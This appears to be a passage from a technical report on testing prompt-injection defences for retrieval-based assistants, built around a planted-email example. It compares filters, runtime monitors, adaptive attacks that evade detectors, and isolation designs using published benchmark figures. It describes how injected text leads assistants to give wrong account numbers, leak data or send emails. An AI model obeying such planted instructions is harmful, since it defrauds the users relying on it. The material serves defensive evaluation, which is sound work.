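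Next, the tester collects real questions and the chunks the assistant retrieves for them. The sample should include documents that legitimately tell the reader to do something, such as payment instructions, genuine notices of new bank details, and staff training material about prompt injection.

Fixed benchmarks often leave out documents that contain helpful instructions, which makes detectors look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires the agent to read at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a request to log in first. Combining these tasks with injected ones produces 560 attack cases. The table shows how three input filters performed with GPT-4o.

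| Filter | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard kept attack success very low, but they also blocked instructions that the agent needed, so a tester who measured only attack success would overrate them. PromptGuard 2 did no harm when there was no attack, but when it detected one, it discarded the tool's whole output, including the useful parts.

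Li and colleagues used a single standard attack format and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. But the filters are the main cause of the lost usefulness, and ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced usefulness just as severely with the other models in the main comparison.

Real documents make a better test than invented ones. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that one detector had an F1, a score combining precision with the true-positive rate, above 0.98 on held-out text from its own dataset, but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related texts from public collections. Training on specially constructed harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but not on the public texts. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. The researchers chose the public texts to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary documents should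 be lower.

Recent models also raise many false alarms when used as detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 38,675 pairs of web pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection (the clean-twin design). Most of the injections came from real websites. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its accuracy implies that it missed about a fifth of the attacks on HTML pages, compared with 3% to 4% for Astra.

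A much smaller detector, trained on other pairs from the same dataset, flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of the clean pages and had the best F1 scores. The researchers built this detector themselves, and several of them work at Perplexity, whose browser agent supplied the real pages. The result still suggests that a company with enough examples from its own system may do better with a small trained detector than with a large general model.

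### Run the whole pipeline

The tester should place the attack where a real attacker could. For Halden, this means sending the planted email to a copy of the accounts mailbox, letting the software index it, asking ordinary questions, and letting the assistant answer and use its tools. The copy needs invented bank details and a mail server that delivers nothing externally.

Skipping a stage can change the result, because the software may split the instruction between two chunks or the search may not retrieve it. Format also matters. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, detection of some types of attack fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when the models read pages as Markdown, a simple text format, even though the full injection was still there.

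*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) introduces OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark that covers the path from importing a document to answering a question. It is built from 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, each with a harmless counterpart. The injected instructions are in places such as hidden text and image descriptions, which people may not see but which often survive importing. Guo and Wei tested keyword and vector search with several open models, retrieving five chunks by default.

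Guo and Wei tested three defences. Sanitisation removes hidden or off-screen text, and normalisation removes invisible characters and standardises look-alike letters. The third requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence in its answer. They also ran a test on 2,350 real blogs, product documents and forum pages, first with the original attacks and then with adapted ones. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the injected instruction.

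| Defence | Benchmark pages | Real pages, original attacks | Real pages, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalisation | 21.3% | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitisation | 13.1% | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All three | 4.7% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

Sanitisation and normalisation together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and 154 milliseconds at the 95th percentile.

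The low success rates are less reassuring for the Halden example, because about half of the attacks that still worked were visible commands in the body of a page, much like the planted email. Guo and Wei also left testing against attackers who fully know the prompts to future work, so the last column does not show the worst case.

OpenRAG-Soc doesn't include a runtime monitor, and its tests end at the generated answer, so it can't measure Variant C. A company could add a monitor to the same kind of pipeline and extend the tests to tool calls.

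Software judged whether the model had obeyed the injected instruction. People who checked a sample found that the software caught 89% of the cases of obedience, and that most of the misses they examined were answers that obeyed in different words. (The paper gives the total as 1,200 answers, but its published counts add up to 1,400.) An exact check, such as searching the answer for the wrong account number, avoids much of this uncertainty.

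### Hold out whole applications and attack families

A monitor may do well on a test because it was trained on similar attacks. Splitting the examples at random does not prevent this, because reworded versions of the same attack end up in both the training and test sets. The tester should keep some attack families and some applications out of the training data.

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple text classifier on half the examples from one attack family. It caught 90% of the other half but none of the attacks from other families.

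Liu and colleagues also compared attacks with and without explicit commands. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check texts for malicious instructions, caught 92% of the texts with commands in one family of attacks and none of those without. No text detector in this comparison caught more than 8% of the attacks without explicit commands. On another attack set, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36% when they used a version without explicit commands.

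These detectors had false-positive rates of about 1% or less on the harmless texts, so a test with only explicit commands could have made the best of them look ready for use. The accounts department needs both kinds of attack in its test, because a message such as "Halden's account has changed" contains no command.

Shi and colleagues used a held-out tool to test training meant to make Gemini 2.5 resist injections. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5 when it targeted email, but only from 100% to 94.6% when it targeted the calendar. Two other attacks became much less successful on the calendar, so some of the protection carried over.

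For the Halden assistant, the company could train the monitor on supplier questions and also test it on the contracts department's documents. It should reserve at least one attack family for the final test and look at the results only after it has finished adjusting the monitor.

### Measure the effects on attacks and on normal work

The tester should run each attack with the monitor only recording, to see whether the model follows the injected instructions, and again with the monitor able to intervene. The tester should repeat each case several times because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

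| Measure | For the Halden assistant |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of attacks that produce one of the defined harms, with and without intervention |
| Detection | Share of attacks flagged, counted separately for those the model obeyed and those it ignored |
| False alarms | Share of ordinary questions that cause an alarm, and the number of alarms per day |
| Lost usefulness | Drop in the share of questions answered correctly, both in ordinary use and when a planted email is among the chunks |
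| Delay | Time added to typical and slow answers, and whether the alarm comes before the harm |

Measuring detection can't replace measuring attack success, particularly when the main model does the detecting. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attacked pages and, separately, check the same pages for attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page during the separate check.

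### How many attacks are enough

Suppose the monitor catches all 100 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that probability equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

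A monitor that catches all 100 attacks in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%. For larger tests, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so lowering it to 0.3% takes about 1,000 attacks without a miss.

This holds only for attacks like those in the test. Testing a monitor on a hundred crude injections doesn't measure how often it would miss a subtle one. The attacks also have to be independent. If the 100 consist of ten versions each of ten basic attacks, and the monitor always catches or misses all the versions of an attack together, the test effectively has only ten examples, and the limit is about 26%.

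When a monitor misses some attacks in testing, its true detection rate is more uncertain than people tend to expect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a detector that caught 61% of 84 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 71%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A low false-positive rate matters because attacks are so rare. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs to test about 3,000 independent harmless items without a single alarm.

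### Test with attackers who know the monitor

The tests described so far can use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can learn about the defence and try again. The company should therefore finish by giving skilled testers a full description of the monitor and letting them revise their attacks.

Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of test for eight defences on Gemini 2.0. The user asked for a summary of a calendar event, and the attacker wanted Gemini to copy the user's passport number into that event. The researchers developed the attacks for the fixed test against Gemini without the defence, and those for the adaptive test with the defence in place. They used three automated methods and evaluated every attack on conversations not used to develop it. Without a defence, the best attack succeeded every time. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods.

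| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Markers throughout the retrieved text | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77% | 95% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 6% | 11% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini reviewing the text and its own response | 44% | 66% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68% | 15% |
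| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed attacks against six of the eight defences. The researchers suspect that the other two defences made it harder for the automated methods to find a good attack without making Gemini safer. The fixed attacks still worked, so a company should run both tests and rely on the higher attack success rate.

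The classifier in the last row, which isn't given the attacker's text, did best. The warning also worked well, but it included an instruction not to reveal private information, which could block legitimate requests to share it. These results cover one type of attack on one tool, and the table doesn't include false alarms. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the classifier that reads the retrieved text flagged 82% of harmless cases.

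Fixed attacks also gave a misleading picture of Gemini 2.5. In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated the improvement if they had stopped there. The adaptive attack on the calendar still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

Separately, the researchers tested Attention Tracker on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, because running it on Gemini would have cost too much. With a false-positive rate of at most 10% for any single harmless email, it caught 87% of the attacks from one automated method and 69% of those from another. At a stricter threshold, it raised fewer false alarms but had trouble detecting attacks from the second method. ShieldGemma, an external classifier, did better, with high detection rates and no false positives. The researchers describe no attacks developed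 against Attention Tracker itself, so an attacker who knew about it might lower its detection rates.

Later studies found similar gaps between fixed and adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for agents. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks never succeeded but adaptive ones succeeded 28% of the time, even though the attacker didn't know which defence was in use and learned only whether each attempt had worked. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user named the action. The company's test should therefore include vague requests such as "deal with this email from Halden".

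In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven agents. With up to 64 attempts per task, adapted versions succeeded on 31% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% with the other five. Attacks that only had to change the answer succeeded more often than those that had to change something in an application (81% versus 29% for GPT-5.5). This suggests that an informed attacker would find Variant A easier than Variant C. These rates are for the models without a separate detector.

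Adaptive attacks have defeated many published detectors, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that they got past every detector in its evaluation, even when several were combined. One was DataSentinel, whose developers had reported almost no misses in their own adaptive tests. It is less clear how well detectors that read internal states would resist these attacks. *PIShield* (2025) reports that its detector missed few adaptive attacks, but DataSentinel's failure is a reason to want an independent test. Gupta and Tembey's comparison doesn't settle the question, because their attacker never saw the detectors' scores.

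The company should decide in advance how many attempts its testers get and report how attack success rises with the number of attempts. It should repeat the whole test when it changes the model, because Shi and colleagues found that defences often performed very differently on Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0. Attacks that worked in earlier rounds are useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned, but each round also needs new attacks.

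## Comparing monitoring with input filtering and content isolation

A company can also clean retrieved text before the model reads it (input filtering), or build the assistant so that retrieved text can't determine certain actions or answers (content isolation). The categories overlap because InstructDetector can also serve as a filter and AgentArmor's data-flow rules resemble isolation.

### Hidden text, odd characters and suspicious chunks

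The simplest filter removes text that a person wouldn't see, such as comments in a web page's code and invisible characters. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses in which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 injections, roughly 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers don't display. In Guo and Wei's tests, removing hidden text cut attack success by about half. But an attacker can write the planted Halden email's instruction in visible text, which this filter doesn't remove.

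Attackers also disguise text by encoding it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* describes a filter that standardises characters and decodes common encodings before it searches for known attack phrases. Its algorithm does this to the user's message but not to the retrieved chunks, where an indirect injection would be.

A classifier can catch visible instructions. Rai's filter, nokast-secureRAG, is a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters that reads the question and the retrieved text together and labels them safe, suspicious or malicious. It needs the question because "Delete all previous output" is normal in the manual for a disk utility but out of place in a news article. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote and labelled 5,233 examples. A second, larger model labelled them again without access to the first model's labels, and Rai trained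 the filter only on the examples where the two agreed.

The table compares the filter with four others, which read only the retrieved text. The last column comes from 120 pairs in which the same sentence appears once as legitimate documentation and once as an injection.

| Filter | Attacks flagged | Harmless text flagged | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known phrases | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
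| ProtectAI | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

The comparison favours nokast-secureRAG, because the model that wrote its training examples also wrote the test examples, often with the same attack templates. The filter also depended less on the question than its design suggests. Without the question, it still flagged 98.7% of attacks and 3.8% of harmless text, so the question helped mainly with ambiguous sentences. If one item in a thousand were an attack, a false-positive rate of 2.6% would mean that fewer than 4% of alarms were genuine.

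The filter also missed nearly all knowledge poisoning, flagging 0.7% of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, compared with 14.3% for the same model before training. Rai considers such passages outside the filter's purpose because they contain no instructions, and he recommends a separate check on facts. The filter takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request, mostly because it writes a short explanation before the label.

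### Deleting the injected part

Discarding a whole chunk also discards the facts in it. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of deleting only the injection. They built two datasets, Inj-SQuAD and Inj-TriviaQA, each with 900 questions and documents containing injected instructions to promote a product, a phishing link or propaganda.

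The filter first checks the whole document with a small classifier. On documents from a different source than its training data, the classifier caught 92% to 100% of attacks, depending on their type and position, but flagged 12.4% of clean documents. It flagged no clean documents from the same source as its training data.

If the classifier flags a document, the filter can remove the injection in one of two ways:

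- **Segmentation** splits the document into sentences, classifies each one, and joins those that look clean.
- **Extraction** has a trained model copy out the injected instruction, and software then deletes the longest matching stretch of text.

Which defense works better depends on where the injection is. In a fake-completion attack, the planted text contains a fake reply to the user's question, so that the task appears finished, followed by a new instruction. The table shows how often this attack succeeded against Qwen2-7B, a small, older model.

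| Position | No filter | Segmentation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 63.4% | 14.1% | 26.1% |
| Middle | 78.0% | 1.8% | 43.9% |
| End | 96.4% | 16.9% | 2.4% |

On clean documents, each method changed answer accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point on each of three models, because the removal step seldom deleted the sentence with the answer, even after a false alarm.

### Keeping only what is relevant

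Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, don't try to recognise attacks. Their filter keeps the parts of the text most relevant to the question, on the assumption that an injected request is usually about something else. It splits the text into spans of at least 50 characters and calculates an embedding for the question and for each span. It then gives each span a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them to maximise

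$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(1-\cos(e_q, e_C)^2\big) - \alpha\sum_i w_i \lVert e_i - e_C\rVert^2$$

Here *e<sub>q</sub>* is the question's vector, *e<sub>i</sub>* is a span's vector, and *e<sub>C</sub>* is the weighted average of the spans, scaled to length 1. The first term rewards similarity to the question, and equals 0.22 at a cosine of 0.6 and 0.51 at a cosine of 0.8. The second term penalises spans that differ from the rest, and *α* is 0.4. After 20 rounds of adjustment, the filter keeps the five highest-weighted spans for short texts, or 40 for long ones, and sorts them by weight. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from these spans.

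The second term provides much of MINE's protection. With Llama-3.1-70B on Inj-SQuAD, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time when the researchers kept just the five spans closest to the question, and 0.55% of the time with MINE. On clean text, MINE lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.2%.

The assumption about relevance is less likely to hold in the Halden example. In these tests, the injected instruction might ask for a shoe advertisement in reply to a question about architecture. But an instruction to give a different account for Halden is highly relevant to a question about paying Halden, so MINE could well keep it. When an attacker who knew the method planted two passages on the document's topic, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time with short texts and 23.2% with long ones. The splitting step is also designed for ordinary prose and may not separate an injection from genuine content in a table,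 which is a problem for invoices.

### Marking text as data

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps all the retrieved text in the prompt but marks it as data and tells the model not to obey instructions inside the marks. It takes little extra computation, but adaptive attacks usually got past the version that Shi and colleagues tested. A related method, the sandwich, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text.

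The layered framework combines a phrase filter on chunks, labels for the source of each part of the prompt, and an automatic check of the answer. Across three models, it cut the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a 4.8% false-positive rate and a typical delay of 61 milliseconds. These figures combine injections typed by users with planted ones, so they don't show how well the framework protects against a planted email.

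### One model plans and another reads

Content isolation accepts that a model may obey planted text and limits what can follow. In the *dual-model pattern*, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model chooses the tool calls without reading untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. For the Halden question, the steps would be:

1. The planning model reads the employee's question and asks for a search.
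2. The software stores the five chunks in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the payment terms in that variable.
4. The quarantined model reads the chunks, including the planted email. The software stores its answer in a second variable.
5. The planner tells the software to show the second variable to the employee.

The instruction in Variant C reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email. The planner could, but it never reads the instruction.

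*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies CaMeL and FIDES as systems that implement this pattern. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a plan-then-execute system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes this design as one in which a trusted planner fixes the tool calls before the system reads any untrusted content. A separate program carries out the plan, and a monitor allows or denies each call. CaMeL also tags data for the monitor to check.

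The guarantee covers the choice of actions, so planted text can't add a step to the plan if the planner, the program and the monitor work as intended. But Dongol notes that an injection can corrupt the quarantined model's answer, and in Variant A the corrupted answer is the harm. Requiring a fixed format doesn't help, because the attacker's account number has the same format as Halden's.

The drawback is that the agent can't freely adapt its plan to what the documents contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today on a to-do list. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. A request to "deal with this email from Halden" has the same problem.

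### Labels that travel with the data

Like AgentArmor, FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data for integrity and confidentiality and gives combined data the strictest of its sources' labels. In FIDES, the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list who may read the data. If accounts and legal staff may read Halden's contract, and accounts and sales staff may read the discount email, only accounts staff may read text based on both.

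A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, since there is no reliable way to tell which part influenced it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks rules such as these:

- A tool call that has real consequences must come from trusted data.
- Data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

If the planner had read the planted email, any attempt to send an email would break the first rule, however harmless the request looked. FIDES therefore hides a tool result from the planner when reading it would make the planner's context untrusted or more confidential. The planner can still pass the hidden text to the quarantined model or to a tool. A policy can also let the planner read an answer that leaves very little room for an attack, such as yes or no. The planted email could change a yes to a no, but it couldn't pass an email address to the planner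 this way.

These rules can be more specific than a ban on all untrusted text. An email tool might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body. If the employee asked the assistant to email Halden's payment details to a colleague, the message would go to the right person but could contain the attacker's account number.

With what Costa and colleagues call appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every planner they tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks, so the hiding step isn't enough alone. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With policies off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, which is roughly how much the extra machinery reduces task completion. Neither comparison measures the total loss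 from replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES.

FIDES's formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of data but not what an attacker could infer from the order or timing of tool calls. The rules also depend on correct labels. By default, FIDES treats a reply to the user as having no consequences, so it doesn't check account numbers or links in the reply.

### Taking tools away after reading

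A simpler form of isolation removes dangerous tools as soon as the assistant reads untrusted text. Dongol calls this a fence and gives a computer-checked proof that it stops injections from leaking data the original plan would not have revealed. The tools must be removed no later than the first untrusted read and never restored.

The theorem assumes that the plan is fixed in advance, that each injection makes a single tool call, and that the user's secrets do not affect when the model obeys an injection. It covers leaks through the content and order of messages, but not through their exact timing. It does not cover harmful actions that reveal no data.

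An assistant with a fence can't send a reply after reading an email, even if the user asked for one. Dongol points out that his definition would also count a monitor as secure if it refused every call, so task completion needs a separate test.

User approval can restore some usefulness, but its safety depends on what the user approves. If an employee approves one use of the email tool, an injected call could use that approval to send something else, unless the approval covers only the exact recipient and text.

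### Reading each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, apply isolation to answer generation. Their system, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into groups, generates an answer from each group, and combines the answers to limit any one group's influence. In the simplest version, each group is a single passage.

Suppose an employee asks for Halden's account number and the assistant retrieves ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine passages, five give the current number, one gives an old number, and three lead the model to reply that it doesn't know. In a simple vote, the planted passage can add only one vote, for the old number or a false one, so the current number wins by at least five votes to two.

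An attacker who controls *k′* passages cannot change the result if the winner's lead among the genuine answers is greater than *k′*. Here the lead is four and *k′* is one. The content of the planted passage makes no difference because that passage never appears in the same prompt as the genuine ones.

Answers written as sentences are harder to count, so RobustRAG extracts keywords and counts each one at most once per answer. It keeps those that reach a threshold

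$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where *n* is the number of answers that don't say "I don't know", and *α* and *β* are settings. A final model call answers the question using only the remaining keywords. With *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 3, seven answers give a threshold of 2.1. The current number appears five times and stays. A false number appears once and disappears. The old number can reach only two, even with the attacker's help, so it disappears too.

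Suppose the name of Halden's bank appears in two genuine answers and the threshold is three. The attacker can meet the threshold by mentioning the name again, or leave the count at two. To certify the result, the researchers generate the final answer with and without such keywords and check that every version is correct. They also repeat the calculation for the case where the planted passage produces no answer. If more than 15 keywords depend on the attacker in this way, they don't certify the question.

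For longer answers, RobustRAG can combine the passages one token at a time by adding up the probabilities that the separate prompts give to each possible next token. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token the model would choose without any retrieved text.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, one version of RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, while ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly. For 38% of questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack. The main tests allowed one planted passage among ten. Against actual poisoning and injection attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

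The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in the planted passage. But it requires knowing the genuine passages and the correct answer, which Xiang and colleagues had in their test data. A company doesn't know these for a live query, so it can't use the proof to check whether the answer is safe. The proof also covers only the answer, not any action that follows.

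RobustRAG would give little protection in the original Halden example, where only the old invoice contains the correct account number. Two of the five passages would produce an answer, so the threshold would be 0.6 under the settings above. Both account numbers would reach the final prompt, and the model would have to choose between them. Even with many old invoices, voting would fail if Halden really changed banks, because the invoices would outvote the genuine notice.

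Reading ten passages separately also takes ten model calls and, in the keyword version, one more to write the answer. The first ten can run in parallel. However, a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine facts from different passages. Reading passages in larger groups reduces this problem, but then a planted passage can corrupt more of the evidence.

### The Halden variants under each approach

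| | Filtering | Monitoring | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: wrong account number | May remove an obvious instruction, but can miss a plausible bank notice | Can compare the number with earlier invoices | Separate planning leaves the wrong number in the answer. RobustRAG helps if enough genuine passages agree. |
| Variant B: link with the discount | May remove the instruction | Can block the link before the chat window shows it | A quarantined model can still write the link. RobustRAG makes the leak much harder. |
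| Variant C: email to an outsider | May remove the instruction | Can refuse the tool call | Separate planning or a fence stops the email |

In Variant A, the dual-model assistant follows its plan exactly. It searches, has the quarantined model read the chunks and shows the employee the result, which includes the attacker's account number. If the assistant also made payments, FIDES could block a payment to an account number from an untrusted email. It would also block a payment to a genuine number from the same mailbox unless the company had a way to mark that invoice as trusted.

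Variant B depends on the same model call reading both the planted email and the discount. With separate planning, the quarantined model reads all five chunks and can put the discount in the link. A rule about who may read the answer doesn't stop this, because the employee is allowed to know the discount. To stop it, the company would have to treat every link or image address as a message to an outside server. In RobustRAG with single-passage groups, the model call that reads the planted email doesn't have the discount, so it has nothing confidential to add even if it writes the attacker's link. The keyword count should also remove an address that appears in only one answer, provided enough other passages produce answers.

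Filtering acts earliest and can remove an injection when an email enters the store, which protects every later run. But at that point nobody knows whether the model would obey the text, or whether the result would be a wrong number or a stolen contract. A filter must therefore treat a harmless prank and a serious attack alike. A monitor can use the proposed answer or tool call as evidence, but it must flag the attack before the harm occurs.

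### What the shared benchmarks show

Phan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of filtering and monitoring. They tested Llama-3.1-70B on 694 questions from Inj-SQuAD and on InjecAgent, in which a tool result contains instructions for an agent to call a harmful tool. The table shows results averaged over five styles of attack. A run counts as valid if the agent produced a properly formatted tool call, even if it didn't complete the user's task.

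| Defence | Correct answers | Attack success, questions | Valid agent runs | Attack success, valid agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 70.5% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.2% | 56.6% | 93.8% | 70.8% |
| Sandwich | 68.2% | 29.4% | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' filter | 69.0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MINE | 91.9% | 0.6% | 90.2% | 2.1% |
| MELON | 30.2% | 14.2% | 99.2% | 8.5% |

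MINE did best overall on the questions, but the injected instructions had little to do with them, which suits a relevance filter. MELON, the only runtime monitor in the table, was designed to compare tool calls and did badly on written answers. It did much better on agents, particularly with Qwen3-30B, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against MELON and 0.1% against MINE.

Chen and colleagues' filter has a serious weakness that its average score doesn't show. With the filter, 75% to 89% of answers were correct on four of the attack styles, but only 4% were correct on the fifth, which uses a natural-sounding conversation to lead into the injection. No attack succeeded, but the filter had removed the information needed to answer. Chen and colleagues' own test didn't reveal this because they measured lost accuracy on clean documents.

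With long documents and no attack, MINE took 0.78 seconds per question, including the answer, while Chen and colleagues' filter took 2.06 seconds. MINE was faster partly because it passes much less text to the model.

Phan and colleagues did not test an isolation system, but FIDES and MELON both ran on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which allows a comparison. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack, while MELON let 0.24% succeed. MELON's developers reported that the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 80% to 68%, whereas the FIDES figures compare its task completion with that of another planner, so the results don't establish which system reduces task completion more.

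RobustRAG's 10% attack success rate isn't comparable with MINE's 0.6% because the questions, models and attacks were all different. RobustRAG also had to resist false statements on the same topic as the question.

### The case for isolation and the case for detection

Supporters of isolation argue that detection isn't a security boundary, because a detector can only make an attack less likely to succeed. Costa and colleagues accept that existing defences might catch an injected email but object that these defences offer no guarantee. Dongol similarly argues that a benchmark of known attacks can't show that no other attack works. An outsider who can email the accounts department can also try many times. With MINE, the attack success rate on long documents using Llama-3.1-70B was 0.4% for ordinary attacks and 23.2% when attackers knew the method. In Variant C, better wording doesn't help the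 attacker if the assistant has no email tool.

One argument for detection is that isolation prevents useful work, because many requests require the assistant to read something and then act on it. A detector can let an ordinary email through and intervene only when something looks wrong. It can also check the content of an answer, which separate planning leaves unprotected.

Isolation also depends on someone writing the right rules, which is hard for a mailbox that contains both genuine invoices and messages from strangers. The company can label all the mail untrusted, but then the assistant can't use an invoice to make a payment. If the company trusts mail from known suppliers, an attacker can forge a supplier's address. A rule that permits something it shouldn't will do so every time, without raising an alarm.

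I find the argument for isolation stronger for tools and the argument for detection stronger for answers.

The Halden assistant never needs to send an email to answer questions about payment terms, so the company can withhold the email tool during those runs without losing any functionality. The account number and any link still need to be checked before the employee relies on them.
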